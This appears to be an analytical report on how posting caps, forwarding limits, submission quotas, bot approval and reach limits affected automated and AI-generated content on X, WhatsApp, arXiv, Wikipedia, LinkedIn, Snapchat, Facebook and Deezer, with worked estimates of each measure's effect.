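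The Reddit experiment posted only fifteen AI-generated comments a day, but that was enough to worry Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab. She was more concerned about the forum than about individual users. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, she asks whether people will still trust that they aren't talking to bots, and whether the community can serve its purpose if they don't.

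The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. The university later gave the principal investigator a formal warning. It at first told the moderators that suppressing the results would be disproportionate, then announced that the researchers had decided not to publish them. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company was preparing formal legal demands.

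### Networks that post in bulk

Some operators post in bulk. In *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026) examined Chinese-language accounts whose posts X's software had labelled as Japanese. They counted an account as coordinated if at least half of its posts used wording that several accounts had posted and at least one had posted more than once. Between May 2024 and March 2026, they found 734,173 coordinated accounts with about 495 million posts, an average of 674 each.

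The median account lasted about 1.8 days from its first post to its last. Dividing the mean of 674 posts per account by 1.8 gives around 370 posts a day, but this estimate is loose because it mixes a mean with a median. A minority of long-lived accounts may have written a large share of the posts. If every account had been active for all 700 days of the study, the average would be only about one post a day. However, the archive leaves out posts that X did not label as Japanese, so the accounts may have posted more than it contains.

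If 370 a day is roughly right, the accounts would exceed X's current combined limits of 50 posts and 200 replies a day, but they were far below the limit of 2,400 that applied throughout the study. Among accounts that had sent at least a thousand mentions, the median coordinated account had sent 2,465, to nine recipients. If X counted every mention as a reply, sending that many would take a little over one day under the old limit and more than 12 days under the current one, and few of these accounts last that long.

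The accounts would therefore hit the tighter cap, but their operators could adapt easily. To match the total volume of accounts posting 370 times a day, an operator would need about one and a half times as many accounts if it used both allowances, and seven or eight times as many if it made only original posts. These operators register accounts in bulk, a median of 8.9 seconds apart. X had suspended 97% of the accounts by the time Ichikawa and colleagues checked, but the network kept posting through the two years of the study.

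It is also unclear how much readers would gain from a cap. The most common text, a fragment about "an opportunity to make money", appeared more than 65 million times. Political claims made up 0.038% of the posts. Among posts that drew at least a thousand reactions, most of the reactions came from other coordinated accounts. A filter for repeated text would probably catch most of this without any cap. Because Ichikawa and colleagues searched for repeated wording, they would have missed any operator who used a language model to vary it. Their figures cover crude bots, which predate language models and still exist, and are weak evidence of how much language-model agents post.

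Automated accounts in a smaller campaign on X wrote many posts in total but few per account. Lykousas and Patsakis (2025), in *Just in Plain Sight*, collected posts that advertised illegal websites under a set of hashtags. They classed an account as automated if it had posted twice within 60 seconds. By that test, 731 accounts were bots, and they wrote 223,980 posts in nine months, more than 99% of the total. Each bot averaged 306 posts, or a little over one a day if every account was active throughout.

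They probably were not, and the age of the accounts helps to narrow the range. The 383 accounts that were less than a week old when they posted averaged 65 posts each. A cap of 50 would affect the average account in this group only if it published nearly everything on one day, and it would then have to delay at most 15 posts until the next day. Another 330 accounts were more than a year old and averaged 599 posts. Under a cap of 50, the average account in this group would need at least 12 days to publish its posts, a small constraint in a nine-month campaign. A cap of 2,400 would not affect the average account in either group, even if it posted everything in one day.

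The view counts are another reason to doubt that a cap would have helped. The new accounts wrote about an eighth as many posts as the old ones but received almost as many views (2.1 million compared with 2.2 million), or about 85 views per post compared with 11. Readers apparently found the posts by searching for the hashtags, so an operator who had to post less could have dropped the posts that hardly anyone saw and lost few views.

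Some accounts got around Twitter's old daily cap by deleting posts, according to an analysis of more than a billion deletions cited in *Attentional DoS* (Toya, Sugano and colleagues, 2026). To enforce a cap, a platform has to count deleted posts too.

### Reposting the same thing again

An X user can undo a repost and then repost the same item, which puts it back in followers' timelines. Toya and colleagues measured this practice, which they call repeat reposting, from April 2025 to March 2026, using posts that X had labelled as Japanese and that had at least 1,000 reactions. They counted only cases in which an account reposted the same item at least three times, and found 34.5 million repeats by 357,044 accounts, an average of about one per account every four days.

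The average is misleading, because 8,685 habitual accounts were responsible for 88% of the combinations of account and repeated post. But even if those accounts had made every one of the 34.5 million repeats, they would have averaged only

34,500,000 / (8,685 × 365) ≈ 11 repeats a day.

This is far below a cap of 50, let alone one of 2,400. Some accounts could still have hit a cap if they also posted other things or did all their reposting in a few weeks. But most of the volume came from many accounts reposting the same posts. In one example, 2,661 habitual accounts repeatedly reposted a Chinese-language advertisement for making money. Toya and colleagues warn that limits on individual accounts may miss this pattern, and recommend looking for groups of accounts that keep reposting the same posts.

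They also compared posts that had early repeats with similar posts that had none. The number of people who later reacted depended on the reposting account's usual reach and did not rise with more repeats. Among posts reposted by accounts with similar reach, those with repeats grew about as much as those with a single repost. The comparison can't establish cause, since accounts choose what to repeat. Still, it suggests that a stricter limit on repeats would spare followers some clutter without much reducing the number of people who engage with a post.

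### Heavy posters who are people

By contrast, 81% of the 151,409 repeated posts that contained political or election vocabulary were each repeated by only one account, usually fewer than ten times. Toya and colleagues could not tell whether such an account belonged to an organised campaign or an enthusiast.

*Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, *Science*, 2024) examined 664,391 registered American voters on Twitter during the 2020 presidential election. About 0.3% of them, 2,107 people, accounted for 80% of the fake news the group shared. These supersharers were disproportionately older, female and registered Republican, and they reached 5.2% of the registered voters on the platform. Their activity didn't look automated, and they seem to have persistently retweeted by hand.

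The 80% figure is a share of fake news, so it doesn't show how many supersharers would exceed 50 posts a day. Retweeting also takes only one or two clicks, and X's current wording doesn't make clear whether the new cap covers retweets. But the study shows that high volume alone doesn't prove an account is a bot. A cap low enough to limit the heaviest automated accounts may also limit some human supersharers, which a platform could see as a benefit or a drawback.

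### Which operations a cap can reach

| Operation | Estimated posts per account per day | Does a cap of 50 bind? | Does a cap of 2,400 bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich experiment, 13 surviving accounts | About 1 | No | No |
| Coordinated Chinese-language accounts | Around 370, very uncertain | Probably | Not for the average account |
| Hashtag campaign, 731 accounts | About 1 over nine months, more in bursts | Only in bursts | No |
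| Habitual repeat reposters, 8,685 accounts | At most 11 repeats on average | Rarely, if reposts count | No |

A cap is most likely to limit posting by short-lived accounts. An operator who expects to lose an account in two days has to post hundreds of times a day to get much use out of it, while one whose account will last for months can post more slowly. Quick removal makes a cap more effective because it pushes operators towards rates at which the cap applies. Bulk spammers are the obvious case, and X's cut from 2,400 to 50 posts a day brought its cap down to roughly the rate at which they post.

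Persuasion and faked support need very few posts from any one account, so even the tighter cap barely restricts them. A researcher had to read every comment from the Zurich accounts before it went out, so a less scrupulous operator who skipped that step could post faster. But even with an allowance of 200 replies a day, 13 accounts would have to write 2,600 comments a day before they all hit the limit. That is more than a third of r/ChangeMyView's normal traffic, and the operator would have replied to every new post there long before reaching it.

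## What happened when services capped posting?

X's tighter cap should have affected bulk spammers most, but it is hard to establish whether it did, because X changed several other things in the same months. WhatsApp, the research archive arXiv and Wikipedia have also limited how much people or programs can send, for different reasons and with different results.

### X in 2026

X acted against automated accounts and spam at least six times in 2026, and the posting cap was the third measure.

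| Date | What X did | What the measure acts on |
|---|---|---|
| January | Cut off "InfoFi" apps, which rewarded users for posting | The money in posting |
| 23 February | Stopped most programs from replying to strangers through its API | Automated replies |
| May | Cut the cap for unverified accounts from 2,400 posts a day to 50 posts and 200 replies | Posts per account |
| July | Began to remove accounts that fish for engagement from its revenue-sharing programme | The money in posting |
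| July | Removed 42,000 accounts that replied with chatbots | Number of accounts |
| October | Introduced a liveness check for suspect profiles | Number of accounts |

Products such as Kaito's Yaps shut down immediately after the January measure, and the related crypto tokens lost much of their value, according to the OECD's *X Bans AI-Driven InfoFi Apps After Spam Crisis, Causing Crypto Token Crash*. The effect on spam is less clear. The Korean news site DigitalToday reports that Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said in March that the economic incentive for spam would soon disappear. He later said that no technology could solve the problem of spam replies to cryptocurrency accounts, and that bots might account for 80% of crypto activity. The only remedy he still offered was to let an account accept replies only from its followers and their followers, which X was testing for some paying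 subscribers.

In February X restricted automated replies. Until then, a script could answer a popular post within seconds. Now, according to the technology reporter Cubbins, a program can reply through the API only if the author of the original post has mentioned or quoted its account. The restriction doesn't apply to enterprise customers, public-utility apps, or automated posts that aren't replies. Bier called the change closing "the front door". Operators can still try to reply with software that uses the website as a person would, filling in the reply box and clicking the button. X forbids that too, but has to detect it to enforce the rule.

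X then introduced the cap in May without announcing it. Engadget's *X accounts are limited to 50 posts and 200 replies a day* describes how users worked out the change from error messages and a revised help page, which still gives the old figure of 2,400 further down. On that page, X gives reliability, not spam, as the reason for its limits, and says it may lower them temporarily when the site is busy. Engadget and Social Media Today both suggested that the cap could be part of X's campaign against bots. Social Media Today also pointed out that the cap gives heavy posters a reason to pay for a subscription, and that less junk on X would mean better data for Grok, the chatbot that learns from X's posts.

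Whether the cap worked depends on its purpose. If X wanted to relieve its servers, the cap could have succeeded even if it removed no spammers. X does not appear to have published figures on server load or spam from before and after the change.

The nearest thing to a result is a count of removals. The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026) reported the sweep on 25 July, five months after X restricted automated replies and about two months after it introduced the cap. Neither measure, then, had kept automated replies off the platform. Under the cap, 42,000 accounts may still write

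42,000 × 200 = 8.4 million replies a day.

A verification for X costs ten cents on average, so the operators could replace all 42,000 accounts for $4,200. The sweep was also fairly small for X, which removed about 1.7 million spam bots over the preceding year, according to DigitalToday. That is about 4,700 a day, so 42,000 is roughly nine days' worth.

A count of removals is hard to interpret as a measure of success because it rises both when a platform gets better at finding bots and when there are more bots to find.

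Bier described the accounts' operators in more detail than platforms usually do. Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* collects his posts from those days. He wrote that most of the 42,000 accounts had published "thought-leadership slop" about artificial intelligence to gain followers and then sell paid promotion to AI companies. X can cut off an app that pays people to post, as it did in January, but these sponsors deal directly with the account holders. Bier also claimed that 99.99% of spam on X has an economic motive, but he gave no basis for the number, and X can only classify the spam it finds.

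One spammer changed method 40 times in six months, or every four or five days, each time because X had blocked the previous method. Bier said X now takes 12 to 18 hours to respond. If every method lasted that long, the spammer could post for a total of 20 to 30 days out of about 180. By that estimate, X blocked the spammer most of the time, but the spammer evidently still found it worthwhile to continue. Bier's account covers only blocking methods and removing accounts, and does not mention the posting cap.

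Nobody outside X seems to have published a before-and-after measurement of the cap. The best independent data on X end just before the cap. The archives of Japanese-labelled posts that Ichikawa, Toya and their colleagues used both end in March 2026, and NATO's researchers bought their fake engagement in autumn 2025. Any of them could repeat the work, but they would have to separate the cap's effect from that of other measures. *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that by July X was using Grok to expel accounts from its revenue-sharing programme, which would also discourage people from posting for money. A study that ran to the end of the year would also have to allow for the liveness check introduced in October, which *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes.

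### WhatsApp's forwarding limits

In July 2018, WhatsApp began to limit forwarding after false rumours about child kidnappers, many of them spread on WhatsApp, led to mob killings in India that year. Users in India could forward a message to five chats at a time, and users elsewhere to 20. The company extended the limit of five to everyone in January 2019. In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, it lowered the limit to one chat at a time for messages that had already passed through a chain of five or more forwards.

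These limits apply to each forward rather than to a day's total, so a user who has forwarded a message to five chats can immediately forward it to five more. This makes mass forwarding tedious but still possible. The limits did greatly reduce how many people a single forward could reach. A chat could be a group of up to 256 people at the time, so one forward could reach about 5,100 people under the limit of 20, about 1,280 under the limit of five, and 256 under the limit of one.

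Unlike X's cap, WhatsApp's 2020 rule also follows a message from account to account. WhatsApp counts how many times the message has been forwarded, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by opening another account. But anyone can restart the count by pasting the text into a new message.

WhatsApp said that its earlier limits had reduced forwarding worldwide by 25%. In late April 2020, less than three weeks after announcing the stricter rule, it said that the number of highly forwarded messages had fallen by 70%. This is the largest drop in any figure from these four services, but WhatsApp released no data or method with it. WhatsApp had introduced the rule after forwarding surged at the start of the pandemic, and part of that surge may have subsided anyway. The 70% fall would also include any messages that people had begun to copy instead of forward, because WhatsApp counted only messages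 it recognised as highly forwarded.

Since WhatsApp encrypts messages, outsiders can't check the figure. Melo, Vieira, Garimella and colleagues instead simulated how a message spreads in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019), using data from public WhatsApp groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia and a model from epidemiology. People in the model first receive the message, as if exposed to a disease, and may later pass it on. In the simulations, forwarding limits slowed the spread considerably but did not stop a message that people were very keen to share.

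A forwarding limit slows a message's spread, but the message dies out only if each recipient passes it to fewer than one new person on average. Suppose that each recipient passes it to four others and that nobody gets it twice. The tenth round of forwarding then reaches about a million people (4¹⁰ = 1,048,576). If a limit halves the number from four to two, it takes 20 rounds to reach as many people (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). The delay can be valuable because it gives fact-checkers or the police time to respond, but a message that many people want to share will tend to keep spreading.

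The limits applied to everyone, and bulk senders looked for ways around them. During India's 2019 election, Reuters reported that political campaigners were using modified versions of WhatsApp and a $14 software tool to send messages in bulk. WhatsApp was also removing accounts, and said in early 2019 that it banned about two million a month for bulk or automated behaviour. Some of the 25% fall in forwarding could therefore have come from the bans.

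### arXiv's two papers a month

arXiv is a website on which researchers publish papers, usually before peer review. Its problem in 2026 was people who used AI to write too many papers, rather than accounts that ran by themselves. Since 1 October 2026 each person has been able to submit two papers per calendar month. The mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) summarised the details: the limit covers all subjects together and includes rejected papers, but a paper counts only against the author who submits it. A separate limit of three active submissions at a time dates from 2024.

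arXiv presents the cap as a way to protect its volunteer moderators, who check each paper before it appears. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and moderators dealt individually with the few people who went far beyond it. AI removed that limit. arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and the latter led to almost 9,000 support tickets. That is about 22 tickets per hundred papers, compared with roughly 14 per hundred in 2023, so the papers had become more troublesome as well as more numerous. Boboris calls the cap a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

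Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that total submissions rose to a record 42,152 in October, the first month of the cap. This was 1,789 (4.4%) more than in September.

Even when a per-person cap works as designed, total submissions can rise because more people submit. Suppose that in one month 36,000 people submit one paper each and 500 people submit eight each, for a total of 40,000. A cap of two removes six papers from each of the 500, or 3,000 in all. If 5,000 more people submit one paper each the following month, the total rises to 42,000. Most people never reach a cap on either arXiv or X, and 80% of X users never post at all, according to Social Media Today.

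Some of those 5,000 extra people may be helping the original 500. The astrophysicist who blogs as telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round the limit by having different co-authors submit. A team of five can submit ten papers a month, and a physics collaboration with 3,000 members can submit 6,000. This has the same effect as an operator's extra accounts on X, except that nobody has to fake an identity. The biologist Avasthi (2026) points out that arXiv advises co-authors to coordinate who submits, and that the advice works just as well for a paper mill, a business that produces papers for sale.

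October is usually a busy month for arXiv. Price (2018), in *Preprints*, quotes the site's staff as saying that submissions typically spike in spring and fall, and R-bloggers' *Should you Submit Papers before Christmas?* also found high numbers in October and November, without a good explanation. In 2024, with no cap of two, submissions rose around 17% from September to October, from 20,569 to about 24,000. The same rise in 2026 would have produced about 47,000 submissions in October, some 5,000 more than arXiv received. The cap may therefore have held back several thousand papers, even though the month set a record. But this estimate relies on a single earlier year, and the autumn rise may have been weaker in 2026. A last-minute rush did not inflate the September 2026 figure, because arXiv announced the cap on the day it took effect.

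arXiv had tightened other rules over the preceding year. Gault (2026) lists them. In late 2025 arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review. In January 2026 it began to require new authors to obtain an endorsement from an established one, where an academic email address had been enough before. In May it announced one-year bans for authors who submit AI slop. CERN Courier (2026) gives the threshold for a ban as "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as references to papers that do not exist. Submissions kept rising through all of this. The endorsement rule probably makes the cap harder to evade, since a paper mill can't simply register a hundred new authors with university email addresses.

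Avasthi objects that the cap targets the wrong people. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a relatively small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time. Avasthi argues that arXiv should therefore restrict those authors. She adds that submissions in arXiv's artificial-intelligence category grew more than sixfold in two years, while the cap covers every field. Before October, arXiv had a more selective system in which, Gault notes, individual moderators decided whom to limit. But those decisions took up the time of the volunteers the limit was meant to relieve, and a uniform rule doesn't require them.

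Dietterich's complaint also suggests a better test of the cap than the monthly total. He said that good papers could wait days or weeks because moderators were busy with bad ones. If those delays have become shorter since October, the cap has done part of its job, even in a record month. But moderators have as much work as before if the same weak papers now arrive under more names, and the monthly total doesn't show which has happened.

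### Wikipedia's approval system

On X, a program may post until it reaches the cap. The English Wikipedia instead requires other editors to approve a bot before it may edit articles. Once approved, the bot may edit far more than any account on X's free tier may post.

An operator first describes the bot's task to the Bot Approvals Group, a panel of experienced volunteers. The operator has to show that the bot is useful, does no harm and doesn't waste resources, and that other editors agree the task should be done. A trial run usually follows. An approved bot works from its own account, which carries a "bot flag" so that people can hide its edits from the list of recent changes they use to check one another's work. A bot may make about one edit every ten seconds, or one every five seconds if its task is urgent. The slower rate allows 8,640 edits a day, more than 170 times X's limit on original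 posts.

The rules grew out of the activity of a bot called Rambot, which in October 2002 created around 30,000 articles about American towns and counties from census data. Many were dull but useful, and editors have since improved a good number of them. But there were so many new articles that they buried people's edits in the list of recent changes. A flag that hides a bot's edits from that list addresses the problem without reducing the useful work the bot can do.

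Two decades later, bots remain a normal part of the site. Zheng, Albano and colleagues (2019), in *The Roles Bots Play in Wikipedia*, counted 1,601 of them and sorted their work into nine roles, such as fixing links and protecting articles from vandals. Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017), in *Even good bots fight*, found that over ten years bots on the English Wikipedia had undone one another's edits about 105 times each on average, compared with three times for human editors. Geiger and Halfaker (2017) looked at what the edits did and concluded that real conflicts between bots were rare and the great majority of the edits were routine upkeep. One bot would update a link, for instance, and another would update it again when the page moved.

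ClueBot NG is an approved Wikipedia bot that finds and undoes vandalism, often within seconds. It broke down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a stretch. In *When the Levee Breaks*, Geiger and Halfaker (2013) compared those periods with the times when it was running. Without the bot, bad edits took almost twice as long to be undone, though people eventually undid most of them. Because the breakdowns came and went while the rest of Wikipedia carried on, this is good evidence that the bot caused the difference. It is not evidence that the approval process itself helped, because a site with looser rules might also have had ClueBot NG.

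Only operators who want to follow the policy apply, which leaves an obvious gap. In 2015 Wikipedia's editors blocked 381 accounts belonging to a covert paid-editing ring, known as Orangemoody after the first account they found. Its operators charged people and businesses for articles, and in some cases for protecting the articles afterwards. An edit-rate limit would not have hindered the ring, because it needed many accounts rather than fast ones. Editors uncovered it by tracing connections between the accounts.

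Wikipedia also has advantages that a social platform would struggle to copy. Every edit is public, anyone can undo one in a few seconds, and thousands of volunteers watch particular articles for changes. Wikipedia usually has one article on a subject, so a hundred accounts that want to praise the same product have to do it on the same page, in front of the same editors, whereas on X they can each post separately.

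### Did the caps cause the results?

X's sweep in July shows that a limit of 200 replies per account is not enough to keep automated replies away. arXiv's record submissions in October show that a limit per person does not guarantee a lower total. Both conclusions hold whatever else changed at the same time. Neither case shows that the cap was useless, because spam on X and submissions to arXiv might have been higher without it.

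Estimating a cap's effect requires knowing what would have happened without it, which a simple before-and-after comparison rarely shows. WhatsApp could have compared countries instead. For about six months from July 2018, it let users in India forward a message to five chats at a time and users elsewhere to 20. If forwarding had fallen in India but stayed level in comparable countries, the stricter limit would be a likely cause, since worldwide changes to the app would have affected both. WhatsApp would still have had to account for other measures it took only in India, such as removing a shortcut button for forwarding photos and videos. The company had the data for this comparison but released only worldwide percentages.

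X's cap could be studied in a similar way because it exempts verified accounts. A researcher could count spam replies from verified and unverified accounts before and after May. A fall among unverified accounts alone would suggest that the cap caused it, because the February restriction and the July sweep did not single out unverified accounts. The count would also show whether spam had moved to accounts that pay. However, the researcher would need a large, representative sample of replies, including those X has since deleted, and this data is difficult to get.

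Each arXiv paper's page publicly names its submitter and authors, so anyone can identify the people who submitted more than two papers per month before October and check whether their output has changed since. If their papers now appear at the old rate with a co-author as the submitter, the cap has mostly changed who submits the papers.

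## Can a platform cap the total amount of automated content?

A limit on each account or person does not cap the total, because more accounts or co-authors can always join. A platform-wide cap limits all automated content together and can take three forms. A quota limits how many automated posts the platform accepts in a day. With a price, the platform charges operators for each automated post, so the total depends on how many they will pay for. With an exposure ceiling, the platform accepts the posts but limits the share of a reader's feed that they can fill.

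In 2026 Snapchat, LinkedIn and Facebook chose to restrict what they recommend. None of them appears to have announced a daily quota or a price per post, so arguments for and against quotas and prices rest more on reasoning than on experience.

### Who gets the quota?

Suppose a platform accepts 100,000 automated posts a day, and useful bots submit 20,000 while spammers submit 980,000. If the platform takes posts in order of arrival, the spammers can fill the quota soon after midnight, and a bot that detects an earthquake at noon can't post a warning. If the platform picks posts at random, it accepts one in ten, so only 2,000 of the useful posts get through. The spammers can increase their share by submitting more, and at the earlier price of $0.00014 a reply, writing 980,000 posts costs only about $137.

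Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn's 'seems like AI slop' button* that Digg, a link-sharing site, attracted spammers and AI agents within hours of launching a test version. Digg shut down its app in March 2026 and laid off staff. A quota on automated content would have limited the volume of spam, but the spammers could have used it up on the first day.

The platform could divide the quota equally among automated accounts. With 10,000 such accounts, each would get ten posts a day. But this is a per-account cap again, so an operator can get a larger share by opening more accounts. Or the platform could reserve the quota for bots it has approved, as Wikipedia does. That protects useful bots, but the platform has to review each one.

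Any quota also counts only the posts that the platform recognises as automated, so it does not limit bots that pass for people. If the platform relied on operators to declare their bots, the quota would restrict only the honest operators.

LinkedIn comes closest to limiting how much automated content it accepts. Its chief product officer, Hari Srinivasan, told users that it blocks hundreds of thousands of automated comment attempts every day and has stopped "billions of other automation attempts" in a couple of months (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button*). In effect, LinkedIn sets a quota of zero for the automation it forbids, so it has no allowance to allocate. The figures don't show how much gets through. A program can retry a blocked comment thousands of times at almost no cost, so a small number of operators may make most of the attempts.

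### A price for each automated post

A fee adds one term to the cost per post worked out earlier:

**cost per post = a/(r × L) + g + f**

Here f is the fee, and the other terms are the cost of accounts and of text. The operator who made 10,000 posts a day under a cap of 50 paid $3.40. A one-cent fee per post would add $100, and the operator could not reduce it by opening more accounts. A seller who charges 5 cents for a fake comment would lose a fifth of that revenue to the fee.

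The same fee would cost a flood-warning bot with 50 posts a day only 50 cents. But a volunteer whose bot translates 5,000 posts a day would owe $50 a day, or more than $18,000 a year, and would probably switch the bot off. A fee favors the operators who value their own posts most, and those may not be the posts readers value. The platform could waive the fee for approved bots, but it would then need people to review them, as with a quota.

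A fee also gives operators a reason to disguise automated posts. If the platform recognises 70% of an operator's posts as automated, a one-cent fee costs the operator 0.7 cents per post on average. The operator can reduce that cost by imitating people better, and the savings from doing so grow with the fee.

### A ceiling on what readers see

A platform could limit automated posts to, say, ten of every hundred posts it shows each reader. The limit would hold whether operators submitted a thousand posts or a million. Spammers could not use up the allowance for everybody, because the limit applies to each reader's feed separately and the platform can choose which automated posts to show by relevance instead of order of arrival. An earthquake warning can still reach people near the earthquake even if spammers have been posting for hours.

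This solves only part of the allocation problem. The platform also has to select which automated posts fill the ten places, and a system that ranks posts by clicks may place spam above a bus timetable. The platform also has to receive and store everything. On arXiv, a ceiling would not have reduced the moderators' work.

A cap on recommendations also does not limit the other ways automated posts reach people. Readers of the hashtag campaign on X apparently found its posts by searching. The marketing firms that flooded r/biohackers wanted chatbots to draw on their posts, which a chatbot can do even when hardly anyone has seen them.

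### What platforms did in 2026

Snapchat's rule for Spotlight, its public feed of short videos, is the simplest. Since July 2026, Snapchat has shown wholly AI-generated videos only to people who follow the creator, according to The Next Web's *Snapchat will no longer recommend AI-generated videos on Spotlight*. This sets a cap of zero on recommendations of such videos. Exempting followers would also suit useful bots, whose readers have usually chosen to follow them.

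Under guidelines quoted in Engadget's *Snapchat is cracking down on AI slop in Spotlight*, Snapchat ranks AI videos made outside the app below human-made ones, even when the creator discloses the use of AI. But videos that people edited or enhanced with Snapchat's own AI tools remain eligible, according to Snap's *Rewarding Authentic Creativity on Spotlight*. Snap can presumably recognise the output of its own tools more easily than that of other companies' tools, but it also has a commercial reason to favour its own.

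LinkedIn limits the reach of posts that it considers generic. The Next Web reports that LinkedIn leaves these posts visible to the author's direct connections but stops recommending them more widely. It still welcomes AI-assisted posts that contain original ideas. In late July 2026, LinkedIn added a button that lets users report a post as "AI slop", and more than a million people clicked it in the first two weeks. Srinivasan then said that members' views of what LinkedIn classified as AI slop were down 40% from a few weeks earlier.

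That is the only before-and-after result for exposure from the three platforms, and it is hard to interpret. LinkedIn was using the reports to tune its classifier, so the definition of slop may have changed between the two counts. Srinivasan also gave only the relative change. A fall from 10% of all views to 6% and a fall from 50% to 30% are both reductions of 40%, but the second leaves slop with five times the share of views.

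Facebook's rule, announced on 2 December 2026, concerns disclosure. Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook expands AI disclosures*, describes how it works:

1. Facebook detects realistic AI-generated video, images or audio that the creator has not labelled.
2. It stops recommending the post and notifies the creator.
3. The creator can add a label, which makes the post eligible again, or ask for a review if Facebook has made a mistake.
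4. If a creator repeatedly fails to label such posts, Facebook restricts the whole profile or Page.

Instagram has adopted a similar rule. Neither platform's rule limits the total, because a feed made up entirely of labelled AI videos would comply. In *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*, some members of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, had argued that high-risk AI content should be demoted or removed from recommendations as well as labelled. Under the December rule, by contrast, a creator adds a label to avoid demotion. The Board also criticised Meta's heavy reliance on creators to disclose their use of AI. The rule goes beyond disclosure, since Facebook now acts on AI use it detects.

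The rule covers realistic visuals and audio, so it doesn't apply to a language-model agent that posts only text. It is also unclear how many still images the rule will affect. Before the change, Meta's help page required labels for realistic video and audio but not for images.

Other services let users limit automated content for themselves. Pinterest users can reduce the AI-generated content in their own feeds, as Hutchinson notes. The music service Deezer plans to add a switch by the end of 2026 that removes wholly AI-generated tracks, including from search results. Users' preferences differ. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that, across eight countries, 41% of people who stream music wanted to filter out wholly AI-generated tracks, while 61% would listen to one at least once out of curiosity.

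### AI-written posts and automated posts

Most of these measures restrict AI-generated content, whoever or whatever posts it. That is a different category from automated posting, although the two overlap:

| | A person posts it | Software posts it |
|---|---|---|
| **A person or a fixed template supplies the words** | An ordinary post | A weather bot or news feed |
| **A language model writes the words** | Someone pastes in a post that ChatGPT drafted | A language-model agent |

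A detector that examines text can find posts in the bottom row, and one that examines an account's behaviour can find those in the right-hand column. A platform with only a text detector will miss weather bots and restrict people who draft their posts with ChatGPT. With only a behaviour detector, it will miss the hybrid campaigns Schroeder and colleagues expect, in which real people post AI-written messages under their own names.

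The difference matters particularly for LinkedIn. According to Rogelberg, the detection company Pangram classed more than 40% of long posts and about 30% of short posts there as wholly AI-generated. These figures don't show how many accounts are run by bots. Laura Lorenzetti, LinkedIn's executive editor, says in Entrepreneur's *LinkedIn Is Fighting Back Against AI Slop* that people are publishing 14% more than a year earlier, partly because AI makes it easier. LinkedIn itself offered an AI tool that rewrote users' posts until July, when it replaced it with a proofreader. It therefore handles the two separately, blocking forbidden automation and limiting the reach of generic text.

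### Half of Deezer's uploads, a few per cent of its streams

Deezer reports that nearly 90,000 wholly AI-generated tracks are uploaded to it each day (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). These tracks make up more than half of all uploads on peak days, but only 1–3% of streams. When Deezer began counting in January 2025, AI tracks made up roughly 10% of uploads, according to The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026).

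Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) attributes the gap to the company's own policy. Deezer labels the AI tracks it detects and keeps them out of automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists. It had excluded more than 42 million tracks by August 2026. The policy probably does reduce listening, but some of the gap would exist without it because uploads are all new, while people also stream older music. Suppose half of new tracks are AI-generated and new tracks get 10% of all streams. AI music would then get only 5% of streams, even if listeners played new AI tracks as often as other new tracks. Deezer has not published data that would isolate the policy's effect, such as a comparison of streams for similar AI tracks with and without recommendations.

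Much of the remaining listening is automated. Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue. In this kind of fraud, someone uploads tracks and collects royalties by having software play them. If the 85% still holds, genuine listening to AI music could be as low as 0.15–0.45% of all streams.

A reach limit hardly affects this kind of fraud, because the operator supplies the audience as well as the music. Deezer responds by paying no royalties on streams it identifies as fraudulent. In July 2026 it also said it would delete AI tracks that were used for fraud or had gone unplayed for six months. Deletion limits how many tracks accumulate but doesn't cap uploads. At 90,000 a day, about 16 million tracks would be uploaded before the first unplayed one was six months old.

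Many people can have AI-generated music in their playlists even if it is a tiny part of what they play. Of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one wholly AI-generated track in their playlists, while 74% of streaming users in the survey thought they had none. The two groups are different, and people who switch to Deezer may not be typical. One track is also a low threshold. If only 0.28% of tracks were AI-generated and they were spread evenly, a library of 300 tracks would have a 57% chance of containing at least one.

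### How accurate are the detectors?

An exposure ceiling applies only to the automated posts that a platform detects. Suppose half of the posts a platform could recommend are automated, and it shows none that it recognises as automated. If it recognises 94% of them, then out of every hundred posts it misses 3 automated ones and shows them alongside 50 from people, so automated posts still make up 3/53, or about 6%, of the feed. If it recognises only 70%, they make up 15/65, or about 23%.

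Deezer says its detector does much better than that, missing about 2 in every 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flagging fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. On a day with 90,000 tracks of each kind, it would miss about 180 and wrongly flag fewer than nine. Music generators leave distinctive traces in the sound that people usually can't hear but software can detect, and these differ from one generator to another. Text offers far fewer such clues. LinkedIn says its system correctly identified generic posts 94% of the time in early tests, but The Next Web points out that the company published no false-positive rate, so nobody outside can tell how many original posts it demotes.

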